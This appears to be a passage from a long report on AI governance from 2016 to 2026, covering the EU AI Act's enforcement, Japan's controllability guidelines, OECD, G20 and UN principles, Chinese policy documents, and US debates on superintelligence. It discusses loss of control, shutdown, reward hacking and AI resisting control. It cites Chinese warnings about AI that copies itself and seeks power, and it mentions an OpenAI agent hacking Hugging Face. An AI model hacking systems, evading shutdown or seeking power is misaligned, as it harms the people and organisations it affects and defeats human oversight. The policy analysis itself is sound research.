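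The code's main weakness is that companies choose their own acceptable levels of risk, so a reckless developer could comply on paper unless the AI Office challenges it. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

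### Enforcement by a small office

The Commission created the AI Office within its own staff in 2024. On 2 August 2026, the office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A few days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. An OpenAI agent had just hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

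The office sent its first formal questions that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. One set, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, went to developers, including some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

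Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI that escapes control, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). That is legally plausible, since the Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market. It is less clear that a few dozen evaluators could detect the problem in time. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

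The regular assessments that the expert group requested in 2019 now have a rough equivalent. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to a systemic risk. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026 the office also briefed the Act's advisory forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Such automation could lead to the self-improving AI mentioned in the 2018 draft.

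### The stop button has to wait

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act's timetable. The change is in a regulation of 8 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains, and it took effect on 27 July. The main dates are now:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
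| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties; duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts |

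The expert group influenced the high-risk rules, including Article 14, more than any other part of the Act. These rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. They were delayed because companies need technical standards to know what "effective" oversight means, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 those bodies had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's researchers. The duties for advanced models, which the group influenced little, already apply.

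The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gives the EU more time. Someone who wants strict oversight could object to the delay because it may let more systems avoid the rules. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore sell a recruitment system to private employers in November 2027 without the oversight features, and might never have to add them.

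## How did Japan's call for controllable AI lead to international principles?

Japan proposed international principles for AI developers in April 2016, before the White House, the House of Commons committee or the European Parliament had published anything on the subject. One of the principles was that people should be able to control AI systems. The EU later wrote a similar idea into law, whereas Japan's experts settled on voluntary guidelines for developers. The OECD and the G20 adopted shared principles in 2019, but these did not include a separate principle on control.

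### From "ensuring" control to paying attention to it

Communications ministers from the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016. Japan's minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented eight principles for AI research and development. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed them in a one-page handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. The third was "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans".

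Fear of losing control of AI was part of the background. Before the G7 meeting, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) mentioned predictions that AI would surpass human brains by 2045 and a growing demand for ways to stop AI programs from running out of control. The Japan Times (2016) reported that Takaichi would ask for discussions involving bodies such as the OECD, and the G7 ministers agreed.

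In October 2016 the ministry set up an expert body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, to turn the list into guidelines. Most of its members were professors or executives, including some from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Japan's largest technology companies. Two of them, Hiroshi Yamakawa and Koichi Takahashi, also helped lead a nonprofit that promotes general AI modelled on the brain. The result was the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D GUIDELINES for International Discussions* (2017), published on 28 July with nine principles:

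| Principle | What developers should consider | Nearest OECD principle of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Whether their systems can connect and work with others | None |
| Transparency | Whether people can check inputs and outputs, and explain results | Transparency and explainability |
| Controllability | Whether people can keep control of the system | Robustness, security and safety, in part |
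| Safety | Harm to life, body or property | Robustness, security and safety |
| Security | Attacks, accidents and unauthorised control | Robustness, security and safety |
| Privacy | Personal data, private life and communications | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Ethics | Human dignity and individual autonomy | Human-centred values and fairness |
| User assistance | Helping users and giving them choices | Human-centred values and fairness, in part |
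| Accountability | Answering to users and others affected | Accountability |

Of the conference's nine principles, eight came from Takaichi's list and one, collaboration, was new. Her ministry had written of "ensuring" control by humans, but the conference wrote that developers "should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems", which they could do without achieving control.

### Testing before release, supervision afterwards

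The conference advised developers to assess the risk of losing control of a system before releasing it. It recommended verification and validation, which it took from the research agenda attached to the 2015 open letter. The main dangers to look for were reward hacking and unintended behaviour caused by the system's continued learning in use. Developers could test for these, for example, by experimenting in a laboratory or a sandbox (an isolated computing environment).

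The conference also asked developers to consider whether people or "other trustworthy AI systems" could supervise a system effectively. Supervision meant monitoring and warnings, backed by the ability to shut the system down, cut it off from the network or repair it. The conference asked for this only as far as the technology allowed.

AI supervisors would help where a system acts too fast, or on too large a scale, for people to follow. But a developer would first have to establish that the supervisor was trustworthy, which is the same problem as with the system it supervises. The conference gave no method for doing so.

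Its staff had been more demanding seven months earlier. Their issues paper of December 2016, reproduced in the communications ministry's *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017), cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the work of Orseau and Armstrong on interrupting AI systems. Several of its proposals shrank or disappeared:

| Subject | Issues paper, December 2016 | Draft guidelines, July 2017 |
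|---|---|---|
| Tests in a closed space | Required before public use if the risk of losing control is high or uncertain | One "conceivable" method |
| Supervision and shutdown | Developers should make sure they work | Developers should consider whether they work |
| Emergency stops | Guidance on technical standards and procedures | No standards |
| AI that improves itself or develops other AI | How should people supervise it? | No separate mention |
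| Certification | Voluntary, by an independent body | Nothing |

Yoichiro Itakura, a lawyer on the committee that drafted the principles, pointed out that an emergency stop can itself cause an accident. Being able to switch off a self-driving car is a narrow form of control, and doing so in the fast lane could cause a crash. He wanted the experts to work out how a system should hand control back to a person, but the final draft does not cover this.

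An earlier expert group at the ministry had also called for work on controlling an AI's abilities, for example by restricting its access to the outside world, and its motives, for example through its goals and rewards. Bostrom had made the same distinction. The 2017 draft includes ways to restrict a system but no advice on choosing its goals, so it is of little help with the shutdown problem, which arises from the way a system pursues its goal.

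### General AI and networks of narrow AI

The conference defined AI software as software that can change its own outputs or programs while in use, by learning or in other ways. It said in a footnote that this mainly meant the narrow AI already in practical use, but could also cover autonomous AI and general AI that worked this way. The guidelines would therefore apply to such general AI, but no principle deals with it specifically.

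The experts expected developers to connect AI systems to each other over the internet. They reasoned that a group of narrow systems might then have varied and sophisticated abilities that none of them had alone, so a country could face some of the risks of general AI even if no one had built it.

Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher on the drafting committee, warned that a system made of many simple units may behave very differently from the units themselves. For example, drivers who each brake sensibly can together cause a traffic jam that nobody could predict by testing one driver. The conference asked developers to watch for unintended events when their systems connect with others, and to coordinate their efforts to control risks. It did not say who should be responsible for the whole network. The other official reports of the period largely ignored interactions between AI systems, and in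 2025 the think tank IAPS was still asking the American government to fund research on them.

The guidelines exempt development inside a closed space, to respect academic freedom and because such work would affect society less. This exemption is sensible for most research, but for a very capable system it relies on the closed space containing the system, and the conference did not ask anyone to check that it would.

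### Why companies and researchers objected

The ministry asked for public comments on the issues paper, and some respondents thought the principle of controllability was unrealistic because nobody could be sure of stopping an AI safely. They wanted principles for deciding which risks society would accept. The conference replied publicly that developers should do what their technology allowed and be open about the limits of their control, and that the principle was not a standard they had to meet. This reply largely concedes the objection, since a developer that cannot stop its system could satisfy the principle by admitting it.

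Others wanted to restrict the guidelines to AI that was not autonomous. When the conference consulted again, on its draft report, one objection was that general AI was far off and that including it could needlessly limit the freedom of research. The conference kept general AI in because the technology was advancing quickly. Since the guidelines were not binding, they placed little burden on researchers and offered little protection.

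The Tokyo machine-learning company Preferred Networks made a stronger criticism in May 2018, while a government panel was drafting Japan's national AI principles. Its *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018) argued that the conference's definition covered ordinary software. A Japanese typing program, for example, reorders its suggested characters based on the user's earlier choices. A rule that must also suit such a program cannot be very strict for dangerous systems.

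Preferred Networks also saw no technical path to general AI. It warned that discussions based on fiction could distract from realistic risks, citing a story by a communications ministry team about a family's humanlike robot. The company wanted to focus on engineering methods for machine learning, as JASON had in the United States.

An objection to certification changed the draft most. The staff had suggested that an independent body could certify AI systems whose developers volunteered, which would have given outsiders a way to check developers' claims. If a certified system caused an accident, its user might bear less legal responsibility, and the service provider or developer might bear more. Critics replied that certification would discourage developers, and the conference deleted the idea, explaining that people might mistake it for a compulsory public scheme.

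In *Japan's Response to New Technologies* (2018), the law professor Souichirou Kozuka also observes that the guidelines avoid both enforcement and legal liability. He suggests that they may have been meant to give developers a "safe harbour", so that a company that followed them could at least show that it had no bad motive.

Some businesses disliked even voluntary guidelines. In *AI ガバナンス検討会の検討についての意見* (2019), Japan's main business federation, Keidanren, warned that a companion document for organisations that use AI could discourage companies from using the technology. It asked the ministry to retitle the document as a discussion of issues, so that nobody would take it for a list of requirements. But another commenter on the ministry's principles for AI users objected that non-binding rules were unpredictable and would deter investment, and asked for properly designed law instead.

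### From Japan to the OECD and the G20

The OECD held a forum on AI in November 2016, and in October 2017 it organised a conference in Paris with the Japanese ministry. According to Kozuka, two members of the Japanese expert body presented the draft guidelines there. In 2018 the OECD appointed a group of more than 50 experts to prepare its own principles. The group included Susumu Hirano, who had chaired the committee that drafted the Japanese principles.

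The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI on 22 May 2019, with the support of its 36 member countries and six others. The fourth of its five principles is that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should work properly in normal use, in foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing an unreasonable safety risk. Another principle is that there should be safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". The 2019 text did not include a recommendation that developers make sure people could shut a system down.

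The Recommendation also does not mention general AI, though the OECD discussed it briefly the following month in a long report, *Artificial Intelligence in Society*. The OECD called general AI hypothetical and said that experts disagreed widely about it and wanted realistic timescales. It also reported broad agreement that general AI might arrive during the twenty-first century and would greatly amplify the opportunities and risks of narrow AI. The report did not explain how people might keep control of general AI.

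Japan chaired the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2019. On 9 June the G20's trade and digital ministers endorsed AI principles that they described as drawn from the OECD's, and the countries' leaders welcomed them in Osaka three weeks later. This brought in countries outside the OECD's agreement, including Russia, India and China. China's own expert committee also published AI principles that month.

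Japan helped to start the OECD's work. Its influence on the content is harder to establish because the OECD's experts had many other sources, including the EU's ethics guidelines, published the month before the OECD's principles. The OECD did not keep controllability, the Japanese principle most closely related to long-term risk, as a separate principle.

### Human responsibility at the United Nations

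Two advisory bodies in the UN system considered who should be responsible for a machine that makes its own decisions. One was the expert commission on the ethics of science and technology at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Its *Report on Robotics Ethics* of September 2017 distinguished robots that follow fixed rules from "cognitive" robots, which learn and choose among options. It recommended strict legal standards for fixed-rule robots, and codes of practice and a precautionary approach for cognitive robots, because nobody can fully predict what cognitive robots will do. It also called for a person to be able to take control where a robot could cause serious harm or death.

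The commission wanted people to keep control over weapons and the use of force. It also thought it wrong to call robots "persons" while they lacked qualities such as free will and self-awareness, so it sided with the European Parliament's critics.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, led by Melinda Gates and the Chinese businessman Jack Ma. In June 2019, the panel recommended that developers design autonomous systems so that people can explain the systems' decisions and be held accountable for their use. It also wanted audits and certification, the idea that Japan's experts had dropped two years earlier. On weapons and similar uses, it said that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines."

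Neither body considered an AI that might resist human control. Accountability makes developers more careful, but it works only if the people held responsible can control the system.

### What governments adopted after 2019

In November 2021 UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It states that "as a rule" people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, which allows exceptions.

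The OECD revised its text in May 2024, when 47 governments, including the EU, adhered to it. Under the revised text, there should be mechanisms for people to safely override, repair or decommission a system that might cause undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is very close to what the Japanese conference wrote about shutdown and repair in 2017. However, the OECD was responding to the spread of general-purpose AI, and no known document links the new wording to the Japanese draft.

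| Request | Grade by late 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2016: discuss international principles, with the OECD's help | Accepted and carried out | OECD and G20 principles, 2019 |
| Japan, 2017: check that people can supervise, stop and repair AI | Later matched | OECD revision, 2024 |
| UN panel, 2019: audits and certification | Later matched in part | Checks on some high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, which do not yet apply |
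| UNESCO commission and UN panel: people keep life-and-death decisions | Later matched in part | UNESCO recommendation, 2021; no binding ban on autonomous weapons known |

Japan chaired the G7 again in 2023 and started the Hiroshima AI Process. Through this process, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct that October for developers of the most advanced AI. In the code, the G7 asks developers to test their systems before and after release, and to consider the risk of models that copy themselves or train other models. The code therefore addresses AI that develops other AI, a question Japan's experts had left out in 2017.

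At home, Japan continued to rely mainly on voluntary rules. In 2024 the government merged the 2017 draft and two later sets of guidelines into a single document, the AI Guidelines for Business, according to the communications ministry's *AI事業者ガイドライン案 概要* (2024). That September, Preferred Networks told officials in *AIの法制度について* (2024) that soft law was the right approach and that it would be hasty to legislate so soon after the guidelines.

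Parliament passed a mild AI law anyway in May 2025. It created a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and lets the government investigate cases of harm and advise companies, but it has no fines. In November 2025 the government consulted the public on the outline of a national guideline under the law, and the 352 comments included calls for rules with penalties. A second consultation in December brought 377 more comments, and some respondents wanted a legal duty to label AI-generated material. The government adopted the guideline that month without making it binding. Sanae Takaichi, who had presented the eight principles at Takamatsu, was prime minister by then.

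The UN took up monitoring instead of control. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise research each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over US objections. The panel's work resembles the milestone reporting that White House officials recommended in 2016, but it is international and public. The panel cannot tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI.

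On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year". Such oversight would go further than the Japanese, OECD and G20 principles, which give no one the job of checking whether anybody follows them.

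### What a voluntary principle can be shown to have changed

The OECD's work most clearly affected the wording of other documents. The US standards agency NIST adapted the OECD's definition of an AI system for its 2023 risk framework and credited the source. EU lawmakers brought the AI Act's definition close to the OECD's revised version, so a voluntary text helped determine which systems a binding law covers.

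It is much harder to show that a principle changed how anyone built an AI. A company may add a stop function because a customer demands it, machinery law requires it, or its engineers think it sensible. To show that the principle was the reason, a researcher would need records of a decision it changed, or a comparison with similar developers who had never heard of it. The wording makes this harder, since it is almost impossible to prove that a developer failed to "pay attention" to controllability.

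Surveys give only limited evidence of whether businesses follow the AI Guidelines for Business. The communications ministry's *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケート・ヒアリングの結果 概要* (2025) found that 79 percent of the businesses surveyed knew of the guidelines, which doesn't mean they followed them. The ministry itself wanted to move companies from awareness to proper use.

Public reporting produces better evidence. In February 2025 the OECD launched a system in which companies describe how they apply the Hiroshima code, and about twenty organisations, including Preferred Networks, filed the first reports that spring. Preferred Networks states in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it uses the AI Guidelines for Business to help classify AI risks. These guidelines are the successor to the draft whose definition the company had criticised in 2018. An outside audit would be needed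 to establish whether they have changed the systems it builds.

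## What did Chinese official documents say about advanced AI?

China's State Council released its AI plan on 20 July 2017. It wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030 and AI's development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The State Council could give ministries tasks and deadlines, whereas the Japanese experts who published draft guidelines that month could only advise developers. Chinese research bodies soon wrote about general AI and superintelligence more directly than many Western officials did, but the rules that bind Chinese companies mostly deal with other subjects.

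### Three deadlines

The plan's targets appear in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the work of four specialists in Chinese technology policy:

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Level with the most advanced countries | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies lead the world | World-leading overall; China the main centre of AI innovation |
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
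| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations, in some areas | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI's safety | More complete laws and norms |

The State Council acknowledged China's weaknesses, including a lack of major original results and a shortage of high-end chips. It told the Ministry of Science and Technology to set up an office to carry out the plan.

### Research towards general AI

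The State Council ordered research on machines that learn by themselves and generalise well, on computing modelled on the brain, and on brain-inspired systems with common sense. A machine with all these abilities would be close to general AI, though the State Council did not define general AI or set a date for it.

The State Council probably ordered some research on general AI in its plan, as a small item in a long list. Under the first of eight fields of basic research, the Chinese text calls for mathematical models and theory of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for general AI. The English translators wrote "common AI data models and theories". Their reading is possible, since *tongyong* can also mean "common" or "general-purpose", and the State Council used it that way elsewhere in the plan, for computing architectures. But six months later, a research institute under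 the industry ministry used the full term for AI that reaches human level.

The State Council also asked for "hybrid" intelligence, in which people work together with machines. It wanted these systems' learning and thinking to "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It set this goal for people and machines combined and did not say that machines should reach it alone, so the passage is not evidence that it wanted superintelligence.

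### What "controllable" meant

The State Council expected AI to disrupt employment, law, privacy and international relations. To limit the damage, it ordered:

- an early-warning mechanism for AI security;
- continuous forecasting of where the technology was going;
- supervision of the whole process, from the design of algorithms to the use of products;
- tests for complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability;
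- a shared testing platform, and safety certification.

The list was ambitious for 2017, when few Western reports proposed supervising AI design. The forecasting resembles the milestone monitoring that White House officials had recommended, but the State Council did not connect it with general AI. The council told officials to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

The State Council's 2017 AI plan came closest to discussing loss of control in a sentence on international cooperation, which called for China to study shared problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". The plan did not explain the first term. Translators of Marx use the same Chinese word for alienation to describe the process by which something people have made comes to dominate them, so the State Council may have meant robots that escape human control, but it may also have meant something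 vaguer.

The plan therefore orders ministries to make AI more general and to keep it controllable, but gives no instructions for what to do if these goals conflict. The 2016 American research plan had the same gap.

The vocabulary is also ambiguous. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may be worried about a malfunction, a hacker or political unrest. The State Council wanted to use AI to detect changes in public psychology and keep society stable. "Controllable" also has more than one meaning. A government think tank wrote in 2018 of the "secure and controllable" development of chips and sensors, meaning that China should not depend on foreign suppliers. Counting every use of "controllable" as concern about runaway AI will greatly overestimate that concern.

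### General AI in the white papers of 2018

The fullest official Chinese discussion of general AI from these years is in a document about technical standards, CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018版）* (2018) ("White Paper on AI Standardisation"). CESI, the institute under the industry ministry that used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, wrote it with 29 other organisations, including Tsinghua University, Huawei, Tencent and the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM and Intel. A department of the national standards agency guided the work, according to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. The white paper therefore had official backing, but it was not binding.

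CESI defined general AI as AI that reaches human level, adapts to challenges from its surroundings and is aware of itself. The last condition makes general AI seem more remote than the American definition does, since a machine might do everything a person can without being aware of anything. CESI saw little progress towards general AI. It cited American private-sector experts and the National Science and Technology Council, who thought general AI was at least decades away. CESI was citing one opinion twice, because the council had taken its judgement from the experts.

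CESI also reported a mainstream view that more computing power and data would never be enough to match human intelligence, and that people would first have to understand how intelligence works, which might take centuries. But CESI described a shortcut in which engineers would map the brain's structure with better instruments, build a device that copies it, and train the device through contact with its surroundings. CESI thought this might be possible within decades, because the engineers would not need to understand why the device worked. It did not discuss how they would control a machine that was as capable as a person and that they did not understand.

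CESI's chapter on safety, which Jeffrey Ding translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), is about AI in general. CESI warned that an AI system needs no further instructions once it has started, and that its designers may be unable to predict the risks. Because the initial settings influence what the system achieves, CESI asked for value alignment, saying designers should make the system's goals consistent with "the interests, ethics, and morals of most humans". It expected good settings to keep a system's decisions relatively safe in new environments. That December, the EU's experts were less confident of this, at least for AI that improves itself.

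The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that wrote about chips, published a white paper on AI security in September 2018, excerpted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). In it, CAICT advised China to make AI more consistent with human values and to avoid an AI arms race between countries. It also wanted international research to move AI from specialised towards general intelligence. It listed this alongside requests for more robust and explainable AI, so it seems to have seen generality partly as a way to fix the faults of narrow systems.

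### From "superintelligence" to "increasingly advanced AI"

On 25 May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a Chinese research institute, released the fifteen *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The last principle encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of general AI and superintelligence. Another calls for cooperation across countries and disciplines to avoid a "malicious AI race". The OECD's principles, adopted three days earlier, do not mention general AI, and the EU's ethics guidelines, published in April, put superintelligence in a footnote.

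The science ministry and the Beijing city government back the academy, according to the technology site Packt Hub. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) reported that its partners included Peking and Tsinghua universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry alliance to which Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent belonged. These are some of China's most important AI developers, but the principles were not government policy. They did not specify who should conduct or fund the research on superintelligence, and they did not assign anyone to check whether the partners kept their commitments.

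The government's own experts were more cautious. In March 2019 the science ministry set up the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. On 17 June the committee published eight principles (New America, *Translation*, 2019). In the fifth, it asked developers to keep improving the controllability of their systems and to make them auditable "gradually". In the eighth, it called for research to anticipate risks from "increasingly advanced AI".

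The committee kept the request for research but left out the terms "general AI" and "superintelligence". Yi Zeng, the scientist who had led the drafting of the Beijing principles, was a member, so the committee knew of the earlier wording. No known public record explains the change. The committee had more official standing than the Beijing academy, but its principles were not binding either.

These Chinese documents mention the danger that a machine might come to resist control, but none explains how this could happen. By contrast, American officials had listed specific failures in 2016, such as reward hacking, and had requested specific research.

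### Concern or signalling?

Chinese officials may have been sincerely worried. The American think tank CNAS (2019) reported that a senior scholar at a Chinese military think tank had privately supported "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. He also thought such control would be uniquely difficult, because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. Someone who only wanted to sound cooperative would have had little reason to mention these difficulties. However, he was talking about weapons, and even his private remarks to a foreign visitor may have been diplomatic.

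The other reading is that the documents served China's interests abroad and at home. Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks, who work from the Chinese texts, argue in DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* that the government wanted a "right to speak" on international standards. Chinese representatives had largely missed the chance to shape the rules of the internet, and officials did not want to repeat this with AI. This gave the government good reason to publish principles that foreigners would recognise.

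Domestic politics also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Lower bodies repeat what leaders say, so the same phrase in many agencies' documents may reflect one person's opinion. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, to watch for AI's potential risks and keep it secure, reliable and controllable. A year later China's cybersecurity standards committee opened a white paper with his instruction (CSET, *AI security standardization white paper*, 2020).

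The two readings are compatible, and Western governments also had mixed motives. CESI's white paper is some evidence of real concern, because it discussed unpredictable AI and was written in Chinese for engineers who write standards. A rule that burdened Chinese developers in order to keep advanced AI under control would be stronger evidence.

### Which rules bind developers

In September 2021 the expert committee published voluntary ethical norms that go further than its 2019 principles. Under the norms, people should be able to stop an AI system at any time, and AI should always remain under human control. The committee presented the norms as carrying out both the State Council's plan and its own principles.

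The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other government bodies issued binding rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Companies must follow "core socialist values", use lawful training data and, if their service could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not cover loss of control of AI. They also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can train a very capable model and use it internally without being subject to them.

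In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework as non-binding guidance. It warned that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The revised framework of September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework's warnings are much more specific than anything in the documents of 2017 to 2019, and close to the list in the EU's code of practice, though that code rests on binding law.

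The Chinese government addressed its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 to other countries, so the plan does not bind developers. It calls for assessing risks, testing systems and sharing information about threats, and it supports the UN's work on AI. Premier Li Qiang presented the plan in Shanghai, where he also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

| Request | Grade by late 2026 | What happened |
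|---|---|---|
| State Council, 2017: first ethical norms by 2020 | Carried out | Expert committee's principles, 2019 |
| State Council, 2017: AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI by 2025 | Partly carried out | Binding rules for some services, but no general AI law by the deadline |
| State Council, 2017: study "robot alienation" with other countries | Unclear | No programme under that name known |
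| State Council, 2017: promote international AI organisations | Carried out in part | China proposed one in 2025 |
| Beijing principles, 2019: research on general AI and superintelligence | Later matched | A network of Chinese AI safety institutions, launched in 2025 |
| Beijing principles, 2019: avoid a malicious race | Not carried out | No agreement to limit competition known |
| Expert committee, 2019: anticipate risks from more advanced AI | Later matched | Safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025 |

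An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to support AI research and strengthen its monitoring of AI risks. It states both aims in one sentence, much as the State Council had included both in one plan. The amendment gives officials a legal basis for supervision but sets no safety test for advanced models.

China's ethics review rules are the ones most likely to apply to a model before its release. China issued a final trial version in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*. Under the earlier draft, outside experts would re-examine certain projects that an ethics committee had already approved, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health. Reviewers would then review those projects again at least every six months. A developer's own committee would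 normally do the first review, so the rules' effect would depend heavily on whether its members were willing to stop a project their employer wanted.

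## Would the same policies have served whether or not the fears were justified?

Few of the official reports of 2016 to 2019 asked governments to do anything specific about general AI. The White House gave the clearest reason, arguing that in the near term the government would need almost the same policies whether or not people were right to fear superintelligence. If that argument was correct, officials lost little by setting the fears aside.

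### How the argument works

The National Science and Technology Council's reasoning has four steps:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The policies the government should adopt in the "near-to-medium term" are "almost exactly the same" if the fears are justified as if they are not.
3. The best way to prepare for distant risks is to work on present problems of security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on more capable AI and how to manage it.
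4. Fears of superintelligence should therefore not be the main driver of AI policy.

The council did not go through actual policies to defend the second step. Suppose a measure costs c, brings a benefit B if the fears are justified and b if they are not, and the chance that they are justified is p. The measure is worth taking if pB + (1 − p)b is greater than c. When B and b are both greater than c, p makes no difference, and people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree on the measure. When only B is greater than c, the answer depends on p. A $10 million programme that would prevent $1 billion of harm if the fears are justified, and achieve nothing otherwise, is worth its cost if p is above 1 percent. The council was in effect claiming that p hardly mattered to any decision the government had to make soon.

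It also assumed that officials would get more warning than they needed to prepare. The council hoped that watching for milestones would provide this warning. But it never said how long the near-to-medium term was, and in a footnote it reported expert estimates for general AI that began at 2030, only fourteen years away. Lawmaking can easily take several years. After ChatGPT's release, the EU needed three years and eight months before it could enforce duties on the developers of the most advanced models.

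Another assumption was that skills learned from working on present risks would carry over to a far more capable machine. Some organisations that wrote to the White House in 2016 disagreed about whether they would.

### What the White House heard

In the responses that OSTP published, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) told officials that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. It did not want "false perceptions of threat" to hold back research. But it went further on safety than the council later did. It suggested using AI to monitor other AI systems and shut them down safely, and it wanted more technical experts on the government's staff. It also asked officials to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, which the council did not recommend. AAAI's reason was that people cannot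 oversee a system that acts much faster than they can follow, and its example was high-speed trading, where firms were already in an "arms race" to decide as quickly as possible.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, thought fears of "rogue AI" rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. It argued that existing laws already covered AI well and that broad regulation would be a mistake, though it supported government help for basic safety research. In a separate response, Nate Soares, then the director of MIRI, wrote that researchers feared a system that would pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when its programmers had chosen the wrong ones. He said their worries had little to do with machines becoming conscious and rebelling.

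In *Public Interest Comment*, written for the libertarian Niskanen Center, Hagemann (2016) argued for waiting. He used the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can quantify, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Since nobody could quantify the danger of a runaway AI, he wanted officials to avoid alarming language and to regulate only once harm became realistic. This rule is sensible for harms that start small, because regulators can learn from the early cases, but it works badly for a harm that might be permanent the first time it happens. Hagemann still quoted the Future of Life Institute with approval on the need to support safety research.

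The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton complained of "hysteria" about AI, but proposed that the government set up approval mechanisms for AI research like those for experiments on human subjects. That would have been a tighter restriction than anything MIRI asked for. Respondents' opinions of superintelligence evidently did not reliably predict how much control over AI they wanted.

### Why MIRI welcomed the report

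MIRI and Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford both wanted research on long-term safety to start early. The Oxford institute described its four topics, which included keeping a system from resisting interruption, as "shovel ready". Andrew Critch of MIRI argued that ordinary safety work might not be enough, because a powerful system might find clever ways around its constraints. He thought its designers would need the habits of computer security experts, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems, whereas machine-learning researchers were more used to building something and seeing what happened.

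AAAI, by contrast, held that losing control of an AI system was "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. If so, engineers who make self-driving cars safe are already learning most of what they would need for general AI. But if Critch was right, that work teaches them to prevent accidents, while general AI would require them to guard against something more like an opponent.

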